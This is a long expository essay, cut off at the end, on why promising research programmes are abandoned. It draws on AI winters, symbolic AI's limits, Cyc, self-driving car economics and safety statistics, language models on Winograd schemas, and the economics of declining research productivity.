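# Why promising research programmes are abandoned, and what this means for AI progress

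## What an abandoned research programme is, and whether AI had winters

A research programme is a line of work by many people who share a core idea, a set of methods and a list of problems to solve. Programmes usually attract money and recruits with an early success. Many later lose them, often because the remaining problems are harder than the ones already solved. Artificial intelligence (AI) has gone through this more than once since 1956. Writers on the field use the term "AI winters" for periods when funding for AI and interest in it fell sharply, though which periods qualify is disputed.

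A programme stalls when it still has money and people but its progress on its central problems slows or stops. A programme is abandoned when most of its money, people or attention leaves before anyone has solved those problems or shown that they can't be solved. Mathematicians who stopped trying to square the circle after 1882 did not abandon a programme in this sense, because Ferdinand von Lindemann had proved the construction impossible that year. Cyc, a project that the computer scientist Doug Lenat began in 1983 to write down enough everyday knowledge for a computer to reason with, looks like a stalled programme. In *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, a 2024 column in Communications of the ACM, the historian of computing Thomas Haigh writes that Lenat's grand vision never came about, in part because a single consistent knowledge base proved impossible. He also notes that a private company still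 develops Cyc, which has grown to 30 million rules.

The "or" in the definition of abandonment matters because money, people and technical progress don't always move together. Researchers can stay after funding ends, because professors keep their posts when their grants run out. Progress can also differ from both, since a small group with a good idea may get further than a large group without one. Prizes lag behind all of these. Haigh notes in an earlier column, *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’* (Communications of the ACM, December 2023), that four of the first ten winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, were AI specialists. After the 1975 award, the field did not win another for 19 years, so anyone judging by prizes alone would miss the AI boom of the 1980s.

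### Lakatos and Laudan

In a 1970 essay, the philosopher Imre Lakatos gave the best-known account of how to tell a healthy research programme from a failing one. In his terms, a programme has a "hard core" of assumptions that its members agree not to give up, and a "protective belt" of auxiliary hypotheses that they change to accommodate contrary results. Changing the belt is normal. A programme is "progressive" if the changes lead to new predictions, some of which come true, and "degenerating" if they only explain away results that are already known.

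Two cases from astronomy show both the idea and the trouble with it. In the 1840s Uranus was not moving as Newton's theory predicted. Astronomers kept the theory, supposed that an unseen planet was pulling on Uranus, and in 1846 found Neptune close to where the calculations put it. Urbain Le Verrier, who had made one of those calculations, later explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit by proposing another unseen planet, Vulcan. In 1860 this looked like the same move that had led to Neptune, but nobody ever found Vulcan, and in 1915 Einstein explained the oddity with a different theory of gravity.

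The standard objection to Lakatos is that his test sorts programmes only in hindsight. Paul Feyerabend, a friend and critic, pressed it in the same year. He argued that advice to leave a degenerating programme has no force without a time limit, and that any limit is arbitrary because the programme may recover the day after. Lakatos granted much of this, and accepted that a scientist could rationally stay with a degenerating programme if they admitted how badly it was doing. But he also thought that journals could refuse to publish its papers and foundations could refuse to fund it. This leaves the timing to editors and funders, who have no better test than the scientists do.

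One example from AI is the neural network, a program that learns by adjusting the strengths of connections between simple units. Elaine Rich dismissed the approach in two sentences of her 1983 textbook, one of the two leading ones of its day, saying that no attempt to build a learning program from a random network had succeeded. Haigh's *Communications of the ACM* column quotes the passage as typical of the field. Her verdict fairly summarised what most of her colleagues believed about the record so far, but it was a poor guide to what the programme would do next. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published a paper in *Nature* on back-propagation, a method for working out how much each connection contributed to an error and correcting it. Nearly all of today's AI consists of neural networks that researchers train in this way.

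In *Progress and Its Problems* (1977), the American philosopher of science Larry Laudan made the problem less severe by separating two decisions that Lakatos had treated as one. One is whether to accept a theory as the best account available, which Laudan thought should depend on how many problems it had solved. The other is whether to pursue the theory, meaning to spend time working on it, which he thought should depend on its recent rate of progress. A researcher in 1986 could therefore accept that hand-written rules gave better working systems than neural networks did, and still choose to work on neural networks because they had just begun to make progress.

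On Laudan's view, abandoning a programme is a decision to stop pursuing it, and nobody needs to have refuted it first. His criterion has its own weakness. The rate of progress over three or four years is noisy, and early in a programme it mostly reflects progress on the easy problems. But a funder can at least look at it before the programme's outcome is known.

### AI from 1956 to 2026

Most of the dates here come from Haigh's series of columns, which also includes Communications of the ACM's *Between the Booms* (November 2024).

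- **1956.** John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon attended a summer workshop at Dartmouth College that launched the name "artificial intelligence". All four came to favour symbolic AI, in which a computer manipulates explicit symbols according to hand-written rules.
- **Late 1950s.** Frank Rosenblatt built the Mark I Perceptron, an early neural network for recognising images, with US military money. It had a 400-pixel camera, 512 adjustable weights and eight outputs.
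- **1960s.** The Pentagon's research agency ARPA (later DARPA) paid for large symbolic AI laboratories at MIT and Stanford. American money for machine translation dried up after the critical ALPAC report of 1966. In 1969 Minsky and Seymour Papert showed how few patterns a network with a single layer of weights could recognise.
- **1970s.** The Lighthill report of 1973 attacked AI research in Britain. Researchers turned from general reasoning methods to the representation of knowledge. Edward Feigenbaum's group at Stanford built expert systems, programs that apply a human specialist's rules to a narrow task, such as diagnosing blood infections.
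- **1980 to 1987.** Companies bought expert systems and start-ups multiplied. Japan began its Fifth Generation computing project, and DARPA answered in 1983 with the Strategic Computing Initiative.
- **1987 to about 2010.** The market for expert systems collapsed. Many researchers took up probability and statistics. Neural networks had a high-profile success in reading handwritten digits, and in 1996 a digit reader from Bell Labs went into commercial machines that read bank cheques.
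- **2012.** AlexNet, a neural network by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton, beat every other entry in the ImageNet image-recognition competition by a wide margin.
- **2012 to 2026.** Investors poured money into neural networks, and more still after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in 2022. The boom was still running in 2026. Haigh, comparing the two eras in Communications of the ACM, describes the AI of the last century as mostly academic and government-funded, and that of this century as mostly commercial and investor-funded.

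### The panel that made "AI winter" known

The phrase dates from the boom of the 1980s. At its annual conference in Austin, Texas, in August 1984, the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) held a panel on the danger of excessive expectations. Its magazine printed the transcript a year later as *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985).

Drew McDermott of Yale opened with a worst-case scenario set five years ahead. In it, the Strategic Computing Initiative collapses, the Japanese government gets out of computing, every start-up fails and the large companies lose interest. Nobody can get funding for anything connected with AI, so researchers rename their projects. McDermott said that "some" called this condition the "AI Winter", by analogy with nuclear winter, so he did not claim to have coined the phrase. He also said that he thought neither this scenario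 nor a milder version was very likely.

None of the speakers in the transcript describes a chain reaction in which pessimism among researchers spreads to the press, then to the funders, and finally ends serious research. Later accounts often attribute this description, and the warning itself, to Minsky and Roger Schank, or to Schank and John McDermott, but Minsky was not on the panel. Schank, also of Yale, called the press "completely and utterly irrelevant". He was afraid of big business, because large companies were staffing AI groups with people who had read one book on the subject. He expected those groups to disappoint, and the companies' presidents to then complain to officials at the level of the Secretary of Defense. He worried just as much that researchers were leaving science to build products.

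John McDermott, of Carnegie Mellon University, doubted that customers' disappointment would lead to researchers losing their funding. He considered four kinds of false expectation that customers might hold: about what the systems could do, how easy they were to build, how often a project would succeed and how rarely a finished system would make mistakes. In each case, he thought, customers would simply become better informed. An audience member objected that companies training their staff from a book and a tutorial really did have high hopes, and that much of the big money was going to them.

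B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State University expected an "AI dusk", with a smaller and less fragile bubble. Ron Ohlander of DARPA forecast a shake-out among companies but expected government funding to hold up. He was right about the companies but too hopeful about his own agency, which dropped the initiative's flagship project, an autonomous land vehicle, at the end of 1987.

Haigh wrote in a 2024 column in *Communications of the ACM* that the worst case had come true "just as described" by the end of the 1980s. That goes too far, because Japan's Fifth Generation project ran until 1992 and several thousand people still paid to attend AAAI's conference in 1988.

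### The disputed winter of the 1970s

The usual account is that AI had one winter from about 1974 to 1980 and another starting in 1987. Haigh denies that the first happened, and attributes the belief in it more to online summaries than to scholarly history. His main evidence, from his 2023 *Communications of the ACM* column, is the membership of SIGART, the AI interest group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main professional society for computing. SIGART had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969, and 3,500 by mid-1978. Its membership therefore grew by roughly 23% a year during the supposed winter, compared with 19% a year in the four years before it. The ACM as a whole grew by less than 50% between 1969 and 1978, and by 1978 one in eleven ACM members belonged to SIGART.

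Haigh's other evidence comes from Google's Ngram Viewer, which counts how often a phrase occurs in a large collection of books. Use of "artificial intelligence" levelled off for a few years in the mid-1960s, which most histories treat as a golden age, then recovered by 1970 and grew steadily through 1980.

These figures show that people in general did not lose interest in AI after 1973, but they don't settle much else. Joining an interest group takes little commitment, and SIGART's own bulletin described a field with a few highly visible sites, many smaller ones, and some people in other subjects who thought AI might be relevant to them. Membership could have soared at the smaller sites and in other subjects while the highly visible sites were short of money. Some of the growth may also have come from computer science at large. By Haigh's own account, American universities awarded 2,388 bachelor's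 degrees in the subject in 1970–71 and 15,121 ten years later, an increase of about 20% a year. SIGART grew only a little faster than that. The word counts include books that attack AI as well as books that praise it, and several attacks appeared in those years.

Above all, neither series measures money. Haigh concedes that any slowdown at DARPA would have hit the elite laboratories hardest, and that their staff and graduates went on to write the memoirs. He uses this to explain why the winter is so prominent in memory, but it can also support the view that the winter was real. He writes that ARPA reportedly spent more on AI in the 1960s than the rest of the world combined, and that most of that went to MIT and Stanford. If so, cuts at a few laboratories could have greatly reduced the field's total funding, even while SIGART was gaining members.

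Its size is harder to establish. Congress restricted DARPA to work that had a direct military purpose, and the agency's money came with more conditions. At the 1984 panel, a questioner recalled that DARPA had judged its speech-understanding programme of 1970–75 a failure, and that severe cuts to speech research followed. Ohlander answered that the agency had given up that programme for newer interests, but that "the bulk of the AI program stayed intact". He had not been there at the time and was repeating what colleagues had told him, and as DARPA's representative he had a reason to reassure the audience. His remark is still some evidence against a general collapse, but Haigh gives no figures for total spending over time that would settle the question.

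So Haigh is right that the AI research community was growing, but he has not shown that he is right about funding. In the 1970s, funders abandoned particular lines of work, such as speech understanding in the middle of the decade, while the field was gaining members quickly. Funders in the United States had abandoned machine translation slightly earlier. "Winter" is a poor word for this, though it may have seemed apt to a researcher whose laboratory had lost its contract.

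### The slump after 1987

There is little disagreement about the second winter. Haigh calls it the real one and says it lasted two decades. In his word counts in *Communications of the ACM*, "expert systems" was as common at its peak in the late 1980s as "artificial intelligence". Use of both terms fell steeply during the 1990s. By 2010 writers used "artificial intelligence" less than a third as often as at the peak, and the rate was still falling. Haigh also reports there that combined attendance at AI conferences dropped sharply after 1986, reached its lowest point around 1999 and recovered fully only in the early 2010s.

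AAAI's records show that the climb had been steep. AAAI (1985) reported that its membership grew from 3,000 to 6,100 in the year to August 1984, and from 7,492 to 8,651 in the first quarter of 1985. The organisers of that summer's international AI conference planned to cap attendance at 5,000. *The AAAI-86 Conference Exhibits*, a review of the trade show at AAAI's 1986 meeting, put attendance at about 5,100, with 110 exhibitors.

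People who joined AI during the boom evidently did not leave as soon as the market turned, so the peak is less clear than the winter's usual starting date of 1987 suggests. Clancey and Mazzetti report in *AAAI News* that paid attendance at the 1988 meeting was 5,588. The American conference had therefore apparently grown since 1986, although Haigh's combined series was already falling and the number of vendors had slipped to 96. AAAI was also doing well financially, with net income of over $1.1 million in 1987, much of it from tutorials and exhibits. A later AAAI notice still described an organisation that had grown from a conference of 1,000 people in 1980 to one serving over 12,000.

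Most of the attendees were not researchers, either. At the 1988 meeting, 14% of attendees gave their occupation as research scientist, 8% as dean, professor or teacher, and 13% as manager, though some left the question blank. Bruce Buchanan, AAAI's secretary-treasurer from 1986 to 1992, recalled that the expert-systems boom had increased attendance and brought the society substantial income (Buchanan (2005), in *Some Recollections about the Early Days of AAAI*). Much of the later fall in attendance must therefore have come from business visitors who stopped attending. The field lost attention and money when they left, but the fall in attendance overstates the loss of scientists.

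The damage was milder inside universities. Haigh found no evidence that AI courses disappeared or that established professors left in large numbers for other areas of computer science. Grants became harder to get, which hurt graduate students and postdoctoral researchers most. The mood was poor for years. Looking back on 1993–95 in *Whither AI*, Grosz (2005) recalled unmet expectations and continuing concern about a winter.

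The slump may not have been worldwide either. In South Korea, both AI publications and AI funding rose steadily in the late 1980s and early 1990s. Haigh mentions this briefly to warn that historians writing in English have treated AI as almost entirely Anglo-American. His own word counts come from English-language books, so they could not show a Korean boom. One country does not overturn the general picture, but it suggests that part of the second winter was specific to American and British funders and customers.

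A larger difficulty for all of these counts is that the meaning of "AI" kept changing. Mackworth (2005), in *The Coevolution of AI and AAAI*, admitted that the young field had worked hard to keep out pattern recognition, neural networks and even probability theory. After the crash the label became a liability and people dropped it, though some had begun to earlier. At the 1984 panel, an audience member from a Fortune 50 company said its four-person AI group was already trying to stop using the term. In the 1990s companies sold much the same rule-based software under the name "business logic". Neural network researchers had their own conference from 1987, and by the 2010s it was much larger than AAAI's.

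Technical progress looks quite different once this work is included. Speech recognition is the clearest case, because ARPA had classed it as AI in the 1970s. A group at IBM stopped trying to write down linguistic knowledge and instead trained statistical models on large amounts of text, including 100 million words of legal documents from the company's antitrust defence. The group did not call this work AI. By 1984 its system could reliably transcribe speech from a vocabulary of five thousand words, though a mainframe took a night to process each sentence. By the end of the 1990s, ordinary personal computers were transcribing continuous speech well enough to be useful, at about the time attendance at AI conferences reached its lowest point.

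After 1987, customers and funders abandoned expert systems and, more gradually, the assumption that symbolic methods were the main route to AI. Researchers kept working on several of the old problems under other names, using methods that the textbooks of the 1980s had left out.

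## Why early demonstrations fail to extend to harder cases

The symbolic programs of the 1960s and 1970s usually worked on the examples their authors had picked. They struggled with longer problems, because the possible sequences of steps multiply, and outside the laboratory, where they needed ordinary knowledge that a demonstration can do without. They also struggled when they ran long enough to encounter something unusual, since a short trial contains hardly any of the rare events that determine whether a product is safe. The companies that tried to build self-driving cars found this out at great expense.

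### Too many possibilities

Most early AI programs treated a problem as a search. The program starts from one state, lists the available actions, works out where each would lead, and repeats this until it reaches the goal. With *b* actions at every step and a plan of *d* steps, there are *b* to the power *d* sequences to check. If there are always ten actions and a computer checks a billion sequences a second, checking every ten-step plan takes ten seconds, and checking every twenty-step plan takes about 3,200 years.

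| Steps in the plan | Sequences | Time to check them all |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 100,000 | a ten-thousandth of a second |
| 10 | 10 billion | 10 seconds |
| 15 | 10^15 | 12 days |
| 20 | 10^20 | about 3,200 years |

This growth is called the combinatorial explosion. Someone who tested the program on plans of five and then eight steps would see no sign of it. Faster hardware helps little, since a computer a thousand times as fast can handle plans only three steps longer in the same time.

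Newell and Simon knew this and relied on heuristics, rules of thumb about which actions to try first. Their Logic Theorist, which they wrote with the programmer Cliff Shaw in 1955–56, proved 38 theorems from Whitehead and Russell's *Principia Mathematica*. Suppose a good heuristic leaves only three of the ten actions worth trying. The 20-step problem then takes about 3.5 seconds, but a 40-step problem still takes about 385 years. The heuristic makes longer problems solvable, but it doesn't remove the limit on their length. Someone also has to find the heuristic, and one for proving theorems is no use for planning a journey.

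Until about 1970, researchers could still hope to find a method that avoided the combinatorial explosion. Two results then made this seem much less likely. Both concern NP, a class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, even if finding one seems hard. For example, anyone can check that a school timetable never requires a teacher to be in two rooms at once, but finding a timetable that works may mean trying an enormous number of them. In 1971 Stephen Cook proved that one problem in logic was at least as hard as every other problem in NP, and in 1972 Richard Karp showed that 20 more problems, several of them well known in engineering and scheduling, were equally hard. A quick method for any of these "NP-complete" problems would give a quick method for all of them. Nobody has found one, and most computer scientists think that none exists, though nobody has proved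 this.

The AI researcher Michael Wooldridge, quoted by Haigh in Communications of the ACM, says that when his field applied complexity theory to its own work, the key problems in planning, learning, game playing and reasoning turned out to be NP-complete or worse. Haigh concludes that this ended hopes of an ingenious breakthrough, and that progress would now come slowly, from methods that worked in some cases and not in others. Combinatorial explosion was also a main argument in James Lighthill's 1973 attack on British AI research.

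However, NP-completeness concerns the worst case and exact answers. It doesn't imply that the problems people meet in practice are hard, or that nearly optimal answers are hard to find. Programs for Cook's logic problem now routinely handle industrial formulas with millions of variables, although they can fail on much smaller ones. School secretaries also solve a timetabling problem every year. The theory made it implausible that a general method could always be quick and always right, but human intelligence isn't such a method either.

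### Missing knowledge

Haigh describes in *Communications of the ACM* how a generation of Minsky's students at MIT got around the combinatorial explosion by working on "microworlds", simulated settings with so few objects and actions that search became feasible. The most famous program of this kind was SHRDLU, which Terry Winograd wrote for his 1971 thesis. *Cognitive Psychology* devoted a whole issue to it the next year.

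SHRDLU simulated a robot arm that could stack blocks and pyramids of various sizes and colours on a table. A user typed commands and questions in English, and SHRDLU moved the blocks on a screen and typed its answers. Winograd implemented each verb as a small program that acted on the simulated table, so SHRDLU analysed a sentence's grammar and identified what it referred to at the same time. SHRDLU could say whether anything on the table was bigger than every pyramid but narrower than whatever it rested on. It also answered questions about what it had just done, pointed out ambiguous requests and worked out what the word "it" referred to.

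Many researchers expected SHRDLU's techniques to extend to ordinary English, but they didn't. On a table with a few blocks, "it" can refer to only a few things, and a block can be fully described by its shape, size, colour and position. An ordinary conversation about a birthday party draws on facts about presents, children, money and politeness that nobody had listed. Haigh also reports that Winograd later said he had carefully scripted the published dialogue, and that the program was never robust enough to work reliably even in the world of blocks. People had therefore overestimated both how well SHRDLU handled blocks and how far its techniques would extend. Winograd gave up AI research and turned to designing software for people to use.

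Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a philosopher who became MIT's first full-time researcher on machine translation in 1951, described the knowledge problem more than ten years before SHRDLU. His 1960 survey of the field had an appendix that claimed to show that fully automatic, high-quality translation was not feasible. In his example, Little John was looking for his toy box and found it, and "the box was in the pen." "Pen" can mean a writing instrument or an enclosure for small children, and many languages have different words for the two. A reader picks the enclosure without noticing the choice because toy boxes are bigger than writing pens and smaller than playpens, a fact that neither a dictionary nor a grammar contains.

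According to Bar-Hillel, his colleagues' first reaction was always to suggest giving the machine the missing knowledge. He replied that this meant giving it a universal encyclopedia, because there was no limit to the facts that translating a sentence might require. He called the idea "utterly chimerical". He did recommend building machines to help human translators.

Bar-Hillel argued that translation requires knowledge, and that engineers could never supply a machine with enough of it. The first claim is hard to dispute, and AI researchers had accepted it by the 1970s. Haigh quotes Rich's 1983 textbook as listing the need for knowledge among the field's few firm results. Bar-Hillel offered much less support for the second claim. He had shown that the list of necessary facts would be very long, but took it as obvious that nobody could ever put them into a machine.

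Lenat's Cyc project aimed to give a computer system enough knowledge to learn the rest by reading books and newspapers. In Communications of the ACM, Haigh reports Lenat's estimate that this would take about 2,000 person-years, or 20 years for a staff of a hundred. The Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation, a consortium of American companies formed to compete with Japan, funded the project. When the consortium began to break up in 1994, Cyc moved to the private company that still runs it.

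Cyc never reached the point where it could learn mainly by reading instead of having people enter facts by hand. One reason was consistency, since a fact that holds in one setting is often false in another. Vampires don't exist, yet Dracula is a vampire, and a logic engine given both statements without qualification can derive any conclusion from them. Lenat's team dealt with this by dividing the knowledge into separate contexts, each consistent within itself, but someone then had to decide which context applied to a given question. The plan was also weak as research because it depended on Cyc being able to teach itself once it knew enough, and nobody could test this until they had done most of the work.

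Expert systems avoided the problem by staying in narrow fields, where a few hundred rules could be enough. But their owners then found the rules expensive to keep up to date.

### Self-driving cars from 2004 to 2024

Designers can't limit a car on a public road to a small set of conditions they have chosen. DARPA dropped its first autonomous vehicle in 1987, but returned to the problem in 2004 with a race across the Mojave Desert for a $1 million prize. No vehicle finished, and the best, from Carnegie Mellon, covered a little over 7 of the roughly 140 miles. Eighteen months later, five vehicles completed a 132-mile desert course, and a Stanford team won. In 2007 DARPA built a mock town on a disused air base in California, with traffic laws and other moving cars, and six vehicles completed a course of about 60 miles.

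The field had gone from failure to driving in city traffic in under four years. Google started its own project in 2009 and hired leading members of the Stanford and Carnegie Mellon teams. Car makers followed and began to announce dates for self-driving cars. In 2016 Ford promised a car without a steering wheel for ride-hailing services by 2021. General Motors, which had bought the start-up Cruise that year, planned a robotaxi service for 2019. Elon Musk said in 2016 that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, and in 2019 that Tesla would have a million robotaxis on the road the following year. The companies missed all of these dates. Tesla's first robotaxi service began in June 2025, with a few cars in Austin and an employee in each.

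The mock town had no pedestrians, and 60 miles is too short a distance for much to go wrong. Two accidents show the sort of event that was missing. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, at night and away from any crossing. Federal investigators found that the software had classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. At each change it threw away its record of where she had been, so it could not predict where she was going. Uber's engineers had made no provision for pedestrians who cross outside a crossing. (The human driver, who was there to catch such failures, was looking at a phone.)

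In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which also hit her and then stopped. The robotaxi's software mistook the collision for a side impact and pulled over to the kerb, as it would after a minor accident, dragging her about 20 feet. Pulling over is nearly always the right response. California suspended Cruise's permits and accused the company of withholding footage of the dragging.

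Engineers can fix either failure once they have seen it. But there are a great many rare situations, and someone has to pay for the driving needed to find them. Ford put $1 billion into the start-up Argo AI in 2017, and Volkswagen later added an investment worth $2.6 billion. The two companies closed it in October 2022. Ford wrote off $2.7 billion and said that profitable, fully autonomous cars at scale were still a long way off. GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion, and cited the time and money it would take to grow the business. Ford and GM moved their remaining engineers to driver-assistance features, which they could sell immediately.

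The companies left even though no one had shown the problem to be insoluble. Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, had raised $5.6 billion from its parent Alphabet and outside investors two months before GM decided to leave.

### How many miles it takes to show that a car is safe

Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety*, published in 2016 by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, uses simple mathematics to show how much testing rare events require. Traffic in the United States killed 1.09 people for every 100 million miles driven in 2013. The report calculates how far a fleet of autonomous cars would have to drive without a single death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate was no higher than that.

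Suppose that the cars are exactly as deadly as human drivers, so that the chance of a death in any one mile is *F* = 1.09 ÷ 100,000,000. The chance of getting through one mile without a death is 1 − *F*, and the chance of getting through *n* miles is (1 − *F*) to the power *n*. For 95% confidence, the run has to be so long that cars this deadly would complete it only 5% of the time:

(1 − *F*)^*n* = 0.05, so *n* = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − *F*) ≈ 3.0 ÷ 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles.

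A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years to show that they are at least as safe as human drivers, even if they killed no one in that time. To estimate their death rate to within 20%, the fleet would have to drive until about 96 people had died, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human death rate.

The formula also shows that the early mileage could prove little about safety. Google's cars had driven about 1.3 million miles with safety drivers by the end of 2015, without a death. Cars ten times as deadly as human drivers would have had an 87% chance of driving that far without a death.

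*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises RAND's related estimate that it would take 5 billion miles to show a 20% improvement on human drivers, because the estimate relies on a bell-curve approximation that is inaccurate when there are few crashes. The 275-million-mile figure doesn't use that approximation. Its main weakness is that it requires no deaths over that distance. It also uses a national average for comparison, which includes motorcycles, lorries and country roads.

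Kalra and Paddock concluded that no company could drive enough test miles before selling its cars. Waymo instead built up miles while carrying passengers in a few cities. It reported its first million miles without a human driver in February 2023 (Waymo, 2023) and had counted 271.3 million by the end of June 2026. At the pace of over 4 million miles a week given in an earlier Waymo update, it would have passed RAND's figure of 275 million in the first days of July.

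By late August 2026, Waymo cars had been involved in three fatal collisions, none considered Waymo's fault, according to Westword's *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault*. In two, human drivers ran into the back of empty Waymos. In the third, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw him against the side of one. That was presumably the death in Dallas described in CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). RAND's benchmark ignores fault, so all three would count. With three deaths, the same reasoning requires about 710 million miles, rather than the 275 million needed with none. This comparison is rather unfair to Waymo, because the national rate spreads each death over the miles of every vehicle on the road, while the Waymo count includes any death in a collision involving one of its cars. Still, Waymo's death rate remains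 unproven by RAND's standard.

The evidence on injuries is much stronger, because injuries are common enough to count. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas, a reduction of 82%. For crashes with serious injuries or deaths, the reduction is 95%. Waymo did the calculation itself, left freeways out of the human benchmark and could not adjust for the time of day. Its cities also get almost no snow. But an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American body that insurers fund, found a similar reduction of 81% in injury crashes over about 50 million of Waymo's miles, as reported in Auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním*.

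Waymo has also moved beyond the pilot stage. *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026) lists 13 metropolitan areas with a commercial driverless service on 1 September 2026. Waymo dropped its waiting lists in Dallas and Houston in August. In September it completed 1.53 million rides in California alone, 50% more than a year earlier, according to state data in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026).

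Rare cases have still caused problems. In 2025 federal regulators found Waymo cars driving past stopped school buses that had their lights flashing and stop signs out. Waymo updated its whole fleet by November, but the regulators later opened a second investigation because most of the known incidents had happened after the fix, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*. *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* (Miller, 2026) reports a June 2026 recall over cars that had driven past closed ramps into construction zones.

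People still handle some situations that the software can't. Hubbard reports that Waymo's remote staff in California helped a stopped car 161,824 times between July and September, about once every 200 miles. The rate was the same in the previous quarter. Nearly half of the miles were driven without a passenger, so it is unclear how profitable the service is, even if it is safe.

Ford and GM were right that the remaining work would be slow and expensive. They were too pessimistic if they thought nobody would finish enough of it to run a large service this decade. Waymo's success shows that repeated missed deadlines were poor evidence that the goal was impossible, though it doesn't prove that Argo or Cruise would have succeeded with more money.

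### Language models and the old tests

Something similar happened to the knowledge problem, though it took much longer. In 2011 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test made of sentences such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big." The task is to say what "it" refers to. Changing "big" to "small" changes the answer from the trophy to the suitcase, and grammar alone doesn't determine the answer in either case. Levesque called such pairs Winograd schemas, after an example in Winograd's work on SHRDLU. They closely resemble Bar-Hillel's example of the box in the pen.

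In a 2016 contest on problems of this type, the best program got 58% right, not far above guessing. By 2019 the best programs, which were language models, scored around 90% on versions of Levesque's test. Language models are neural networks that learn by predicting words in very large amounts of text. They learned something about which things fit inside which without anyone writing down the sizes of trophies and suitcases for them. This knowledge makes text about packing easier to predict, so the models picked up some of it in training.

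A group at the Allen Institute for AI suspected that such scores overstated the models' ability, since some of the sentences contain word associations that reveal the answer. They collected about 44,000 new problems and removed those that were easy to guess. Even after training on part of this collection, the best model scored 79% on problems held back for testing, against 94% for people. In 2023 OpenAI reported 87.5% for GPT-4. Memorising a few famous sentences can't explain results like these, though "the box was in the pen" is now a poor test because it appears in decades of articles about machine translation.

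Language models also hold the kind of open-ended conversation that SHRDLU only appeared to make possible, and translate everyday text without a human editor. A related approach has partly overcome the combinatorial explosion. In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of Go, a game with around 250 legal moves in a typical position. AlphaGo used neural networks to pick out the few moves worth examining, a heuristic it learned in training instead of getting from a programmer. This is consistent with Cook's and Karp's theorems, because AlphaGo could win without a guarantee of finding the best move.

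Bar-Hillel was right that translation needs knowledge of the world, but he was wrong that no machine could have it. He had found a barrier to writing that knowledge down by hand, which is also where Cyc got stuck. Still, a funder who took his advice and paid for translators' aids instead would have missed very little for the next forty years, because the methods that eventually worked needed amounts of digital text and computing power that did not exist in 1960.

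## Why each further advance costs more research effort

A programme can need more and more research effort to advance without ever meeting a barrier like the one that stopped Cyc. The number of transistors on a computer chip doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2014, a pattern known as Moore's law. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) calculated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that keeping up this pace took about 18 times as much research effort by 2014 as it had in 1971, which means that research productivity, the advance obtained per unit of research effort, had fallen by the same factor.

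### The research productivity equation

Economists who study growth often write the relationship like this:

g = αS^λ / A^β

*A* is the level a technology has reached, such as the number of transistors on a chip, and *g* is the growth rate of *A*. *S* is research effort, which usually means researchers, though AI systems that did research would add to it. The constant α sets the scale.

The exponent λ describes how much adding researchers speeds up progress at a given moment. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. It is below 1 if some of them duplicate each other's work. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find as the technology improves. If β is 0, they don't get harder, and a fixed number of researchers can keep the growth rate constant forever, as many standard models of economic growth assume. If β is 1, each doubling of *A* halves the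 growth rate that the same researchers can produce.

For growth to stay constant, the top and bottom of the fraction have to grow at the same rate. Since *A* grows at rate *g*, A^β grows at rate βg. If effort grows at rate *s*, then S^λ grows at rate λs. Setting the two equal gives

s = βg/λ

For chips, doubling every two years means *g* is about 35% a year. Research effort rose 18-fold over 43 years, or about 7% a year, so chip makers had to double it about every ten years just to keep the same percentage growth. Dividing 7% by 35% gives 0.2 for β/λ.

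These two growth rates give only the ratio of β to λ, so we can't tell from them whether each doubling took more work because good ideas had run short or because the extra engineers got in each other's way. Bloom and his co-authors set λ to 1 in their main results. If λ were 3/4 instead, research productivity in chips would have fallen by a factor of about nine.

### What a flat budget buys

Suppose the industry had kept its research effort at the 1971 level. With *S* constant, the equation implies that growth after *t* years is g₀ ÷ (1 + βg₀t), where g₀ is the initial growth rate. With β at 0.2, chips would have improved as follows.

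| Years after the freeze | Growth per year | Time to double |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 35% | 2 years |
| 10 | 21% | 3.4 years |
| 20 | 15% | 4.8 years |
| 40 | 9% | 7.5 years |

By 2014 a chip would have had about 1,000 times as many transistors as in 1971, compared with about 3 million times as many at the actual pace of Moore's law.

Under a flat budget, a programme slows from the first year but never quite stops. After 20 years, growth would be less than half its original rate. A funder might conclude that the researchers had become complacent, when they were as good as ever and the problems had become harder. Most real budget freezes slow progress more, because the budget is fixed in money and pays for fewer researchers each year as salaries rise.

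Funders can't increase research effort in a field by 7% a year indefinitely. Total research effort in the United States has grown by about 4.3% a year since the 1930s, so a field growing at 7% takes an ever larger share of it. Eventually the field's budget must grow more slowly, and then progress slows even if nobody has lost faith in the field.

### How Bloom and colleagues measured research productivity

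In the working-paper version of the study, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) define research productivity as the output of research, measured by a technology's growth rate, divided by the "effective number of researchers". They mostly calculated that number by dividing spending on research and development by the average pay of men with a university degree. This method gives less weight to less able recruits, as long as employers pay them less.

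| Field | Period | Change in research productivity per year | β, if λ = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
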